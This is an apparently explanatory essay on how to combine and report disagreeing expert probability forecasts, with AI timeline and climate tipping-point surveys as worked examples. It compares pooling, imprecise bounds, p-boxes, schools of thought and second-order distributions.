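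Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* that the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished two possible explanations for an unsteady answer. The person may have an exact belief that is hard to report, in which case more careful questioning would narrow the range. Or they may have no exact belief, in which case the range fully describes what they think. Levi's argument is about the second case, so it doesn't apply to Lewis's forecaster, who says "30% to 50%" but has an exact belief and would bet at 37%.

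The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower and upper bounds as buying and selling prices. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) used this interpretation in a study of climate experts, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, someone with a precise probability of 40% will buy it for anything under 40 cents and sell it for anything over 40 cents. Someone whose bounds are 10% and 80% will buy below 10 cents and sell above 80 cents, but won't trade at prices in between. Bounds of 0% and 100% represent complete ignorance, and someone with those bounds won't trade at all. Critics object to such refusals, but their objections concern how to make decisions.

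Kriegler and colleagues reject second-order distributions, which put probabilities on probabilities, as a substitute for bounds. For Panel A, such a distribution might give a one-in-three chance to each of 10%, 30% and 80% being right. A person who buys and sells tickets to maximise expected winnings would use only the average, 40%, and so would trade at exactly the same prices as someone who had simply said 40%. A defender of single numbers may be happy with that result, but it means that a second-order distribution can't replace the refusal to name a number.

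A wide distribution doesn't make a forecast imprecise. Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI is very broad, but it is still a precise prior with exactly one median. An imprecise forecast would be a set of distributions that allows several medians, and each distribution could be broad or narrow.

### The exchange over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that used intuitive estimates for some of its inputs. A critic made this argument in an online discussion of the forecast, advising forecasters against using distributions much more precise than seems justified. The critic imagined a modeller who is choosing the median for some quantity and can't decide between 40 and 50. The modeller may have no reason to favour either number, or may have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. In either case, the critic would keep the whole range from 40 to 50.

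The critic thought some forecasts should be ruled out. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as the median year for artificial general intelligence, for example, the critic would reject 2060 because AI progress seems too fast for that date to be reasonable.

One of the forecasters agreed that nobody can estimate these inputs with high precision and expected much of the disagreement to last. They still valued the work because an explicit model gives people a new framework for thinking about timelines and shows the forecasters' reasoning more clearly than an account without numbers would. The critic also appreciated how openly the forecasters had described the model's structure, but replied that if their beliefs ought to be imprecise, an imprecise forecast would be a more transparent way to report them and would still include numbers.

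These positions are largely compatible, because a modeller can keep the model and run it with a range for each input. The resulting range may be uncomfortably wide. An input that could be anywhere from 40 to 50 varies by a factor of 1.25, so a forecast that multiplies three such inputs can vary by a factor of 1.25³, or nearly two. If the wait is 10 years at one end, it is almost 20 at the other. Someone who sees the result for only one set of inputs can't know this.

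Another participant defended intuitive estimates by pointing out that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented questions. The critic answered that this is, at best, evidence that people can forecast up to some degree of precision in some fields. It is unclear how far that ability carries over to advanced AI, where forecasters get so little feedback. The critic therefore wanted the range to widen gradually as questions move further from what people have experience predicting. That seems the most defensible version of the view, but it doesn't specify how wide the range should be, and the critic admitted to having no exact guidelines for when a distribution is too precise.

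### Four ways to build the bounds

A panel of experts can supply the width that one forecaster's intuition leaves open. The simplest construction is the envelope, which uses only the lowest and highest forecasts:

lower probability = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

upper probability = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

On Panel A, the lower and upper bounds are 10% and 80%. The forecaster who said 30% could have said anything from 10% to 80% without changing either bound.

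The envelope gives two numbers but doesn't determine which distributions belong to the credal set. The smallest choice is the three forecasts themselves. A common alternative is their convex closure, which adds every weighted average, or linear pool, of the three. Equal weights give 40%, for example, and weighting only the 10% and 80% forecasts, half each, gives 45%. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest forecast or rise above the highest, so the bounds stay at 10% and 80%.

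Stewart and Ojea Quintana report that Levi includes the averages because each one is a possible way to resolve the conflict between the experts, and someone who is suspending judgement shouldn't rule out possible resolutions in advance. But an average can include beliefs that every expert rejects. Suppose two experts both think that a technical breakthrough and a new treaty are unrelated. One gives each event a 20% chance, and so a 4% chance that both happen. The other gives each event 80%, and so 64% to both. The equal average gives each event 50% and both together 34%, although two unrelated events at 50% would happen together only 25% of the time. On that average, news of the treaty would raise the chance of the breakthrough from 50% to 68%, although neither expert thinks the news should change it.

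Using the convex closure instead of the bare forecasts affects decisions only under some decision rules. Other rules give the same answer for both.

With whole timelines, an analyst can build a p-box. The upper curve follows the highest of the experts' cumulative probabilities in each year, and the lower curve follows the lowest. The p-box contains every CDF F that stays between the two:

lower(t) ≤ F(t) ≤ upper(t) for every year t

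In Panel B, the upper curve is for the forecaster centred on 2030 and the lower curve is for the one centred on 2050. Both dates are five standard deviations from 2040, so the bounds on the chance of arrival by the start of 2040 are about 0.00003% and 99.99997%, which tell the reader almost nothing. Reading the p-box horizontally also gives a range of years for each probability. For example, the year by which the event is 50% likely is between 2030 and 2050.

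A p-box includes distributions that no expert holds. Panel B's p-box includes the narrow peak at 2040 that quantile averaging produced, because the peak's CDF runs midway between the two experts' curves. Both experts think arrival between 2036 and 2044 is very unlikely, and every weighted average of their forecasts keeps that agreement, but the p-box allows almost any probability for those years.

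P-boxes are popular in engineering and risk analysis because they are much easier to calculate with than general credal sets. They are also useful when an analyst knows only rough limits on a cumulative distribution. An analyst who has each expert's full distribution loses information by replacing them all with a p-box.

A contamination set begins with one distribution and adds a limited amount of doubt. The analyst chooses a base forecast P₀ and a fraction ε (epsilon), and then mixes the base with any distribution Q whatsoever:

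P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

Suppose the base forecast is Panel A's average of 40%, and ε is 20%. The base contributes 0.8 × 40% = 32%. The unknown distribution Q could assign the event any probability from 0% to 100%, which adds between 0 and 20 points, so the set runs from 32% to 52%.

None of Panel A's three forecasts lies in that range. Covering all three would require an ε of at least 75%, which would widen the range to 10% to 85%. A contamination set shows how much the analyst distrusts the base forecast. It doesn't directly reflect how far apart the experts are, unless the analyst chooses ε to match their disagreement.

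| Construction | Panel A: by 2035 | Panel B: by 2040 | Panel B: from 2036 to 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone, or with all their weighted averages | 10% to 80% | Almost 0% to almost 100% | About 0.1% |
| P-box | 10% to 80% | Almost 0% to almost 100% | Almost 0% to almost 100% |
| Linear pool with 20% contamination | 32% to 52% | 40% to 60% | About 0.1% to 20% |

### Why a group can be less exact than its members

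Stewart and Ojea Quintana think it is often wrong to assume that a group should have a precise probability because its members do, especially when the group is looking for common ground. Most of the literature on pooling has made this assumption, which would rule out a range for Panel A, since every member gave an exact number.

If two scientists disagree about whether a drug works, they can still plan a trial together by relying only on what they both accept and leaving the disputed point open. Levi extended this idea to probabilities, where leaving a question open means not ruling out any of the rival distributions for use in reasoning and decisions. The members of Panel A agree that the probability is no lower than 10% and no higher than 80%, but none of them believes it is 40%. In Levi's view, adopting 40% would be a compromise like those people reach by voting or bargaining. He thought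 a group should instead narrow its range by investigating the question together.

Another argument for bounds is mathematical. The linear pool calculates the group's probability for each event from the experts' probabilities for that event alone, but the result depends on whether the group pools before or after learning a new fact.

Suppose, for instance, that Panel A's members all see evidence they agree is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen by 2035 as if it is not. Doubling their odds raises their probabilities to about 18%, 46% and 89%, which average 51%. If they pool first, doubling the odds of the 40% average gives 57%. The order changes the linear pool by six points, but the panel's range is 18% to 89% either way.

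Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the convex closure also bases the range for each event only on the experts' probabilities for that event, gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling, and keeps any distribution on which they all agree. It also preserves shared judgements of irrelevance. If every expert thinks the treaty has no bearing on the breakthrough, then learning about the treaty won't change the group's range for the breakthrough, even though it changes some of the averages inside that range. The set of forecasts without the averages has all these properties and avoids the false connection between the two events.

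This result makes sense because the set keeps every member's forecast, so pooling early discards nothing the group might need later. A critic could say that the group hasn't really pooled its opinions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that this is true in a sense, but they answer that a set of probabilities still represents the group's opinion and that people can reason and act on it.

The decision analyst Robert Nau raises a more damaging objection about groups whose members give ranges. As more people join, the combined range can only stay the same or widen, whereas a larger group should at least have a chance of becoming more precise. There is also no way to give better-informed members more influence. If a hundred new forecasters joined Panel A and all said 30%, the range would still be 10% to 80%.

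Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that common ground works this way because more people generally have less in common. A group can later reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, although new evidence sometimes widens the range in the short run, an effect called dilation. They also distinguish seeking common ground from using opinions as evidence. An outsider who treats the experts' answers as evidence should update based on how likely the experts would be to give those answers if the event were coming, and how likely if it weren't.

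That distinction limits how far their argument applies to AI forecasts. The argument works well for a panel that wants a fair starting point for joint research. But a minister who reads a survey usually wants to know what the answers show about AI, and for that purpose a hundred forecasts of 30% should count as some evidence.

### When the experts' ranges don't overlap

If the experts give ranges instead of single numbers, an analyst might try to narrow the answer by keeping only the part the ranges share. If one expert says 10% to 40% and another says 30% to 60%, the overlap is 30% to 40%. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, describes this as trusting every expert at once. The analyst accepts every bet that any of the experts would accept, so the combined range is at least as informative as the most informative expert's, and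 adding experts can't make it less informative.

The rule fails when the ranges have no point in common. On Panel A, the forecaster who says 80% would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens by 2035. The forecaster who says 10% thinks it is 90% likely not to happen, and would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who trusts them both could spend almost $1.70 on the two tickets and be certain to lose about 70 cents, because exactly one ticket will pay. Experts who give exact numbers conflict in this way whenever they disagree, so the rule is useless on both invented panels.

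The envelope always exists, but it never narrows as experts join. Troffaes considers using the overlap when there is one and the envelope when there isn't, but rejects this rule because it is unstable. Suppose one expert gives a range of 20% to 50% and another gives 50% to 80%. The ranges overlap only at 50%, so the answer is exactly 50%. If the second expert raises the lower bound to 51%, the overlap disappears and the answer becomes the envelope, 20% to 80%.

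In his own solution, the analyst judges how far to trust each expert and works out bounds from those judgments, which can themselves be imprecise. This handles conflict between experts smoothly but brings back the problem of how to weight them.

### Climate scientists who gave their own bounds

The constructions on Panels A and B all start from exact forecasts. Kriegler and colleagues instead asked climate scientists directly for lower and upper probabilities. Their study is a useful example because its subject resembles advanced AI in some ways. The events had no modern precedent, the available models were poor, and the consequences could be severe.

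Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed an interactive computer questionnaire about possible tipping points, where a small change in temperature could bring about a large change in the climate system. The published results cover five events:

- a reorganisation of the Atlantic's overturning currents
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
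- the dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions

Experts chose the events they felt able to judge and estimated the chance of triggering each one by 2200 under three warming paths. "Triggering" meant starting the change or making it inevitable, since an ice sheet could take until long after 2200 to melt. Nine experts declined to give any probabilities, leaving 43 who gave them.

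Each expert first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable, then rejected any labels on a list of verbal probabilities that didn't fit their belief, and finally gave conservative lower and upper bounds. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. This method had experts exclude probabilities they found unacceptable, which may be easier than choosing the best one.

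The range also let experts express both concern and doubt. A questionnaire that asks about a collapsing ice sheet may lead people to take the idea more seriously than they otherwise would. An expert who worried about this could give a lower probability of zero and a high upper one. The experts gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%.

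Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers by averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. They did not use the envelope, in which a single expert's zero would have pulled the group's lower bound to zero. They included only the "core experts", who had generally rated their own expertise on that event most highly. They also doubted that equal weights were a good way to express ignorance about who was right, so they let the weights vary. In the most cautious version, each expert could have anything from no weight to twice an equal share, and they chose the weights that gave the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound.

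Finally, they calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five events, allowing for the experts' views on how one event would affect the others. The lower bounds were as follows:

| Warming above the 2000 level | Equal weights | Weights from zero to twice an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (under 2 °C) | 10% | 0% |
| Medium (2 to 4 °C) | 36% | 16% |
| High (above 4 °C) | 69% | 56% |

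The upper bounds were almost uninformative, since all but one were about 100%, but the lower bounds were useful. Even on the cautious assumptions, the chance of at least one event under high warming was 56% or higher, so even experts who were very unsure of the exact probability gave no support to the idea that these dangers were remote. Kriegler and colleagues compared this with an economic assessment that put the probability of catastrophic losses at 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% for 6 °C, though they noted that the economic cost of the five events was uncertain.

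The study can't show that the bounds were right, because none of these events has a record to check them against. Participation was voluntary, so the scientists who took part may have been more worried than their colleagues. Even so, Lam and Majszak (2022) note that papers on tipping points very often rely on this elicitation or one of the few others like it.

### Are the bounds too exact?

A person who can't choose between 40% and 50% will probably find it just as hard to say whether the lower bound is 10% or 11%. A range is meant to spare forecasters from choosing one exact number, but it requires them to choose two, so it may seem to make the problem worse.

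This objection has little force against an envelope. Panel A's bounds are 10% and 80% because two people gave those numbers, so nobody had to judge where the range should end. The objection applies only when someone treats the bounds as the limits of reasonable opinion about AI, since a slightly different panel would have produced different bounds.

The best argument for having one person state their own bounds is that a bound is a weaker claim than an estimate. Someone who says "at least 10%" rules out only the probabilities below 10% and doesn't have to compare the rest. If they find it hard to place the bound, they can move it outwards, as the climate scientists did when they gave conservative bounds, and it will still be true to their beliefs. A single estimate can't be moved as safely in either direction. But a person who keeps moving the bounds outwards will end up at 0% and 100%, which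 rule nothing out.

Another way to deal with the problem is to fix the edges of the ranges in advance. An assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards by standard and/or alternative processing*, asked experts in 2021 how sure they were that various treatments would reduce microbes by a stated amount. They could choose a band from the authority's scale, such as 66% to 90% for "likely" or 33% to 66% for "about as likely as not", or give any other range. Because the scale sets the edges of the bands, readers are unlikely to mistake 66% for an expert's finely judged limit. But an expert whose view runs from 60% to 70% doesn't fit within either band and still has to choose exact edges.

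Ranges therefore leave some arbitrary precision in place, but the objection doesn't make them pointless. Moving the edge of a range by one percentage point will usually matter less than choosing between 40% and 50% in the middle, but it could matter a good deal to a government that had promised to act once the lower bound reached 10%.

### One extreme forecaster

Outliers are a bigger problem for the envelope, because its bounds are the lowest and highest forecasts in the panel. Without the forecaster who says 80%, Panel A's range would shrink to 10–30%. If a fourth forecaster said 99%, it would grow to 10–99%. The problem is worse in large surveys, which are almost certain to include some extreme answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so many people answered 0% or 100% that the envelope for nearly every year would cover almost the whole scale.

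The usual remedy is trimming, which removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before taking the envelope. AI Impacts' shaded band is a trimmed envelope that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the forecasts. Trimming the LEAP forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems the same way gives a range of 30% to 81%. These ranges are still wide enough to show serious disagreement, and no single respondent can move them far.

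Trimming needs a large panel. On Panel A, removing the highest and lowest answers leaves only the 30% forecast, and the disagreement disappears. Trimming each event separately can also produce impossible results. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will first reach some capability in the 2030s, another is certain of the 2040s and a third is certain of the 2050s. Each decade then has one forecast of 100% and two of 0%. Removing the highest and lowest leaves 0% for every decade, although all three forecasters agree that it will happen in one of them. The analyst can avoid this by removing whole forecasters instead of single answers, but then needs a rule for deciding who counts as extreme overall.

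An analyst who trims forecasts is mainly judging that extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights. That seems reasonable when a respondent gives 0% for the next thousand years, but much less so when someone's forecast is unusual because they know something the others don't. The analyst also has to choose how much to trim, and if the panel is divided, removing a tenth of the answers from each end can give a very different range from removing a quarter.

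An analyst can report several nested probability ranges instead of one, and attach a level of confidence to each. The philosopher Brian Hill developed this approach and later applied it to climate assessments with Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson. Wider ranges get higher confidence because they rule out fewer probabilities that might turn out to be reasonable. The confidence levels need only be ranked, for example as low, medium and high, and don't need numbers.

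The variable weights from the climate study give one way to build such ranges for Panel A. With three forecasters, an equal share is one third. If each weight can be up to half as large again or as small as half that share, the lowest possible average gives one half of the weight to 10%, one third to 30% and one sixth to 80%, which comes to about 28%. Reversing the weights on 10% and 80% gives the highest possible average, about 52%. Looser limits give wider ranges:

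| Weight each forecaster may have | Range for Panel A | Possible confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one third | 40% | Very low |
| One sixth to one half | 28% to 52% | Low |
| Zero to two thirds | 17% to 63% | Medium |
| Zero to one | 10% to 80% | High |

The table runs from the linear pool in the first row to the envelope in the last. The forecaster who says 80% still affects every row but no longer determines the whole answer. The table also shows how quickly the range widens as the assumptions about the experts weaken.

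The labels in the last column are the analyst's judgement and don't follow from the three forecasts. Another analyst might call the third row "high", or build the ranges around the median of 30% instead of the average. Someone also has to choose which row to act on. Hill proposes choosing according to the stakes, with more serious decisions calling for more confidence and therefore a wider range. Giving each row a probability of being the right one and averaging would avoid that choice, but the analyst would first have to pick a single number within each range, and the result would be a single number again.

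## The case for keeping the forecasts apart

A third option is to leave Panel A's forecasts uncombined and publish them with the reasons behind them. Pooling produces one number and bounds produce two, but neither shows why one forecaster says 10% and another says 80%. Suppose the first expects AI to keep getting stuck on work that needs human approval, while the second expects AI systems to do most AI research themselves before long. A minister given only "40%" or "10% to 80%" would not know what to look for, but one who heard both accounts could ask what early signs would distinguish them.

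### When experts hold different theories

David Keith, who studies climate policy, argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that combining forecasts is rarely appropriate when experts disagree about the underlying science. Averaging treats the share of experts who hold a view as the chance that the view is right, and there is no reason the two should match. The share depends partly on whom the analyst invited. If two more people who share the 10% forecaster's theory joined Panel A and gave the same answer, the average would fall from 40% to 28%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

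Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on interviews with climate scientists, reviews his group's series of such studies in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (2003). In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he says that averaging judgements is reasonable when experts share a picture of how the world works and differ only over some quantity in it, but advises against it when they rely on very different models. The analyst can instead run the rest of the analysis once for each expert. Readers need to know about the disagreement if it changes the conclusion; otherwise it doesn't matter for that purpose.

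Averaging forecasts before using them in a further calculation can badly distort the result. Suppose one expert thinks the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4 months, and another thinks it doubles every 12 months. Over three years, the first expects task length to grow 512-fold and the second expects it to grow 8-fold. Averaging their doubling times gives 8 months, which implies about 23-fold growth and is close to neither forecast.

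At least some AI forecasters disagree about how the world works. In the written reasons that Murphy and colleagues collected with the LEAP forecasts, one expert argued that a bottleneck does more harm as everything around it speeds up, just as delays at the Suez Canal would if world shipping grew dramatically. The expert suspected that the economy has thousands of bottlenecks that nobody will notice until the rest of it speeds up. Better AI test scores wouldn't refute this theory. Other panelists drew different conclusions from progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. One thought it gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another thought it had been immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems in that time.

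*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. It recommends finding out whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and ranks this above reaching a consensus. (Language models drafted most of that review under human direction, so it is better used as a guide to the debate than as another expert opinion.)

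Keith's argument is much weaker when experts share a theory and their numbers differ mainly because each has guessed a little high or low. Averaging then removes some of the error that listing every answer would preserve. A large survey probably contains both this kind of disagreement and disagreement over theory, and three probabilities from each respondent aren't enough to tell them apart.

### Sixteen climate scientists

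In a 1995 study, Morgan and Keith asked 16 experts for probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Ha-Duong (2008) reanalysed the answers in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* and found no range of values that all the experts thought possible. A small minority disagreed with the rest.

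An average gives a minority view little influence because few experts hold it. Ha-Duong objects that scientists should judge a theory on its merits, not by how many people support it. He also had no record of the experts' past accuracy to use in weighting them, and he couldn't treat them as independent because they shared much of their evidence. Anyone who combines AI forecasts faces the same difficulties.

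His solution is to sort the experts into schools of thought before combining their beliefs. Within a school, he uses a rule that assumes every member is reliable but avoids counting shared evidence twice, so fifty members with identical beliefs have no more effect than one. Between schools, he assumes only that at least one of the competing theories will survive.

The method works with beliefs that ordinary probability can't express. Suppose someone knows that a third of the marbles in an urn are white and the rest are black or red, in unknown proportions. Ordinary probability would have to divide the remaining two thirds between black and red. Ha-Duong's framework assigns two thirds to "black or red" without dividing it.

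On Panel A, suppose the forecasters who say 10% and 80% each represent a school, and leave out the third forecaster for now. The rule for combining schools multiplies their probabilities:

both schools support the event: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

both schools oppose it: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

undecided: 100% − 8% − 18% = 74%

The lower probability is 8%, and adding the undecided part gives an upper probability of 82%. This range is slightly wider than the range between the two forecasts because the rule multiplies the schools' probabilities as if they were independent.

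The result depends heavily on how the analyst groups forecasters into schools. If the forecaster who says 30% counts as a third school, the range widens to about 2% to 87%. A school with one member also has as much influence as a school with fifteen, which protects a lone scientist who is right but also protects a crank. The number of people who hold a view is weak evidence that it is correct, but it is still some evidence when they reached the view separately.

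The contradiction in the climate data may also have been less complete than it looked. Ha-Duong notes that experts who gave no significant probability to extreme values might have accepted a very small chance of them if asked. He allowed for this by moving up to 1% of each expert's belief to "anything is possible". Comparing his results with later research, he found that a climate sensitivity below 1.5 °C had become less plausible since 1995, while one above 4.5 °C was still highly plausible. Keeping the schools separate lets an analyst drop or revise one of them after such a change, which is impossible with only the 1995 average because it doesn't show whose beliefs produced which part of the curve.

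### Printing each person's forecast

The simplest way to keep forecasts apart is to print them side by side. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, did this in April 2026 with its forecasts for an automated coder, meaning AI that could take over all the coding work at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

The midpoint is mid-2029, which neither forecaster gave as a median. Separate figures also make later changes easier to follow. If the group published only the midpoint and it moved back by a year, readers couldn't tell whether both forecasters had moved by one year or one had moved by two. Because the forecasts are named, readers can also look up each forecaster's reasons and, eventually, their record.

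Two medians don't show how unsure each forecaster is, so each median needs an interval beside it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together, so the two-year gap between their medians is a poor guide to how much AI forecasters disagree in general. This format also doesn't scale, because nobody will read 1,580 separate forecasts, and a journalist who receives them will probably choose one or average them.

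### Showing the spread across a large panel

With a large survey, an analyst can report percentiles across respondents, as Tom Adamczewski did for AI Impacts with the shaded band on his chart of the 2023 answers. The band covers the middle half of respondents, whose probabilities for automating all tasks or occupations ranged from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He was very confident that the band improved on earlier charts, which had shown only a random sample of individual responses beside the average.

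Some of the band's width comes from merging answers about tasks with answers about occupations, but raw answers varied widely even among respondents who saw the same question in the same format. Among those who gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the median was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%, a spread that neither the wording nor the curve fitting can explain.

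Percentiles can also hide the shape of the disagreement. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities that all occupations would be automated, and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into the two clusters near 0% and 100%. A range covering the middle half of the answers can't show whether they form two clusters or are spread evenly, so a reader needs the full plot. Answers to the questions about tasks didn't split this way for any year.

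Some of the split between the two clusters may come from the question format rather than from two schools of thought. About 85% of the respondents who gave a probability of full automation within 50 years put it at 60% or lower. Since 2080 is only seven years after that 50-year horizon, few of them could be in the high cluster for 2080 unless their fitted curves rose very steeply. The high cluster therefore probably consists mostly of respondents who answered in the other format, naming years for fixed probabilities. An analyst could check this by plotting the responses to each format separately.

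The LEAP team plans to look for clusters across many questions and also to read the panelists' written reasons. The two together would be better evidence of rival theories, since two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons.

### Putting probabilities on probabilities

A second-order distribution keeps the forecasts apart inside one mathematical object. For example, it can give each of Panel A's forecasts a one-in-three chance of being right.

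Kriegler and colleagues objected that, for a single bet, a probability distribution over the forecasts gives the same price as its mean. For Panel A, that price is 40 cents for a $1 ticket. The expected payment is proportional to the probability, so only the average forecast matters. A panel whose members said 39%, 40% and 41% would also value the ticket at 40 cents.

The distribution still shows how much the forecasts differ, which the mean does not. Panel A's three probabilities have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the panel that gave 39%, 40% and 41%.

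That spread changes the value of some bets. Suppose each member of Panel A gives a second capability the same probability as the first and treats the two as unrelated. Their probabilities for both happening are then 1%, 9% and 64%, which average about 25%. Someone who knew only the 40% average for each capability, and treated the two as unrelated, would multiply the averages and get 16%. The second-order distribution gives the higher figure because if the optimist is right about one capability, the optimist is probably right about the other. AI forecasts often involve several related milestones, so the difference could matter.

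A hierarchical model goes a step further and treats the forecasters as a sample from a larger population of possible forecasters. (Ha-Duong's title uses "hierarchical" for something else, the sorting of experts into schools.) A simple version takes the logarithm of each forecaster's odds and assumes that these log-odds follow a bell curve:

log-odds of forecaster i = m + dᵢ

Here m is the centre of the population, and dᵢ is how far forecaster i is from it. Panel A's log-odds are about −2.20, −0.85 and 1.39. Their mean is −0.55, which converts to 36.5%, and their standard deviation is about 1.8. If those estimates were exact, half of a large group of such forecasters would answer between about 15% and 66%. Three people are far too few for exact estimates, so a full model would also use probability distributions for m and the standard deviation.

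The 15% to 66% range describes what other forecasters would say, which may differ from what will happen. If the whole population is too optimistic, a thousand more answers will make the estimate of m very precise but won't correct the optimism. To turn a model of opinions into a forecast of AI, the analyst also has to assume how far the experts might all be wrong in the same direction, which can't be derived from their answers.

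Critics of second-order distributions say they only move the demand for precision up one level. A person who couldn't choose between 40% and 45% now has to say exactly how likely each is to be right, which is surely harder. Putting a further distribution on those chances doesn't help. Suppose an analyst can't decide between equal weights for Panel A, which give 40%, and half weight for the forecaster who says 80%, which gives 32%. If the analyst thinks each choice is equally likely to be right, the answer is 36%, the same as a single set of weights halfway between the two would give. However many levels the analyst adds, they reduce to one exact set of weights.

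This objection seems right when one person is trying to describe their own vague belief. It is weaker when the distribution summarises a panel, because the forecasters supplied the 10%, 30% and 80%, and the analyst invented only the weights. A reader who distrusts the weights still has the three forecasts, although the mean is only as trustworthy as the weights.

It is also unclear what would make a forecast of "80%" right. For a bent coin, the right probability is the share of heads in a very long run of tosses, but nobody can rerun the years to 2035 to count how often AI reaches a given capability. The most workable answer is to attach the weights to the forecasters' theories, so that a weight of one third on the 80% forecaster means a one-in-three chance that their account of AI progress is correct. The theories then have to be specific enough for evidence to favour one over another.

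### Forecasting what the panel will say

Keeping forecasts apart helps only if each one is about the event the reader cares about. The first LEAP report mistakenly presented 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The figure was actually an expected share of panelists' votes.

The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average answer was 28% for the slow scenario and 49% for the "moderate" one. In a footnote to the original report, Murphy and colleagues instead described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

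After readers pointed out the mismatch, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and, on 25 November 2025, its online announcement. It changed only the description of the result, not the question or the numbers.

An example shows how far apart the readings can be. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the panelist expects 90% of colleagues to say so, and if it isn't, 15% of them to say so anyway. The expected share is then

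0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

This panelist should answer 30%, although their probability of rapid progress is 20%. If the footnote's version meant the chance that most panelists choose "rapid", this panelist would also answer 20%, but only because they trust the majority to be right.

The error also leads to misreading the spread of answers. The middle half of experts answered between 10% and 30%. This range measures how much their predictions of a future vote differed, so its narrowness doesn't show that they agreed rapid progress is unlikely. If every expert had predicted a vote of 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow, the spread would have been zero, even though they all expected a deeply divided panel.

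The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's answers and check the forecasts against them. The institute also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair because it involved only one question out of 18. But rewording the report can't show how respondents understood the question. At least one has said that he misread it, so some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities, and nobody can now separate them from the rest.

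The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 AGI question produces a probability, but it is about whether most panelists will agree, so the answers mix each panelist's view of AI with their view of their colleagues. Adding a direct question about AI would let readers tell the two apart, though the institute might have no agreed way to score the answers.

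## What each method shows and hides about a split panel

A report on a panel is faithful if someone who reads only the report can still work out what the forecasters think. Four questions cover most of what that reader would want to know:

- Do the experts disagree?
- By how much?
- How many are on each side?
- Is each expert sure or unsure?

When an event either happens or doesn't, an expert who says "exactly 50%" can't say which way it will go, but has a definite probability for it. An expert who says "anywhere from 5% to 95%" can't say which way it will go and has no definite probability either.

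Faithfulness isn't the only thing people want from a pooled opinion. Stewart and Ojea Quintana list five uses, which they take from Carl Wagner:

- a rough summary of what the members think
- a compromise for making a group decision
- a consensus that the members come to hold after discussion
- the belief an outsider should form after hearing the experts
- the belief a member should form after hearing the others

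Faithfulness is a standard for a summary of the panel's views. A compromise can work well without showing who gave up what. An outsider may have good reasons to ignore half the panel, but needs a faithful summary before deciding which half.

### Four panels of ten

Panels A and B have too few members to test a head count, so this section uses four more invented panels, each with ten forecasters answering the same yes-or-no question. On the unanimous panel, all ten say 50%. On the split panel, five say 5% and five say 95%. On the lone-dissenter panel, nine say 5% and one says 95%. On the vague panel, all ten give the range 5% to 95% instead of a single probability.

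| Panel | Linear pool | Envelope | Set of distinct forecasts | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 50% | 50% | 50% | Ten at 50% |
| Split | 50% | 5% to 95% | 5% and 95% | Five at 5%, five at 95% |
| Lone dissenter | 14% | 5% to 95% | 5% and 95% | Nine at 5%, one at 95% |
| Vague | Needs an extra rule | 5% to 95% | Everything from 5% to 95% | Ten ranges of 5% to 95% |

The linear pool gives 50% for both the unanimous panel and the split panel. Everyone on the unanimous panel thinks the event is as likely as not. On the split panel, five experts are nearly certain it will happen and five are nearly certain it won't, so five will be badly wrong whatever the outcome. A minister who hears that "the experts put it at 50%" will probably picture the unanimous panel. For the lone-dissenter panel, the linear pool gives 14%, which is nearly three times what nine of the ten believe and which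 nobody on the panel gave. The median for that panel is 5%, which matches the view of those nine but does not reflect the tenth's.

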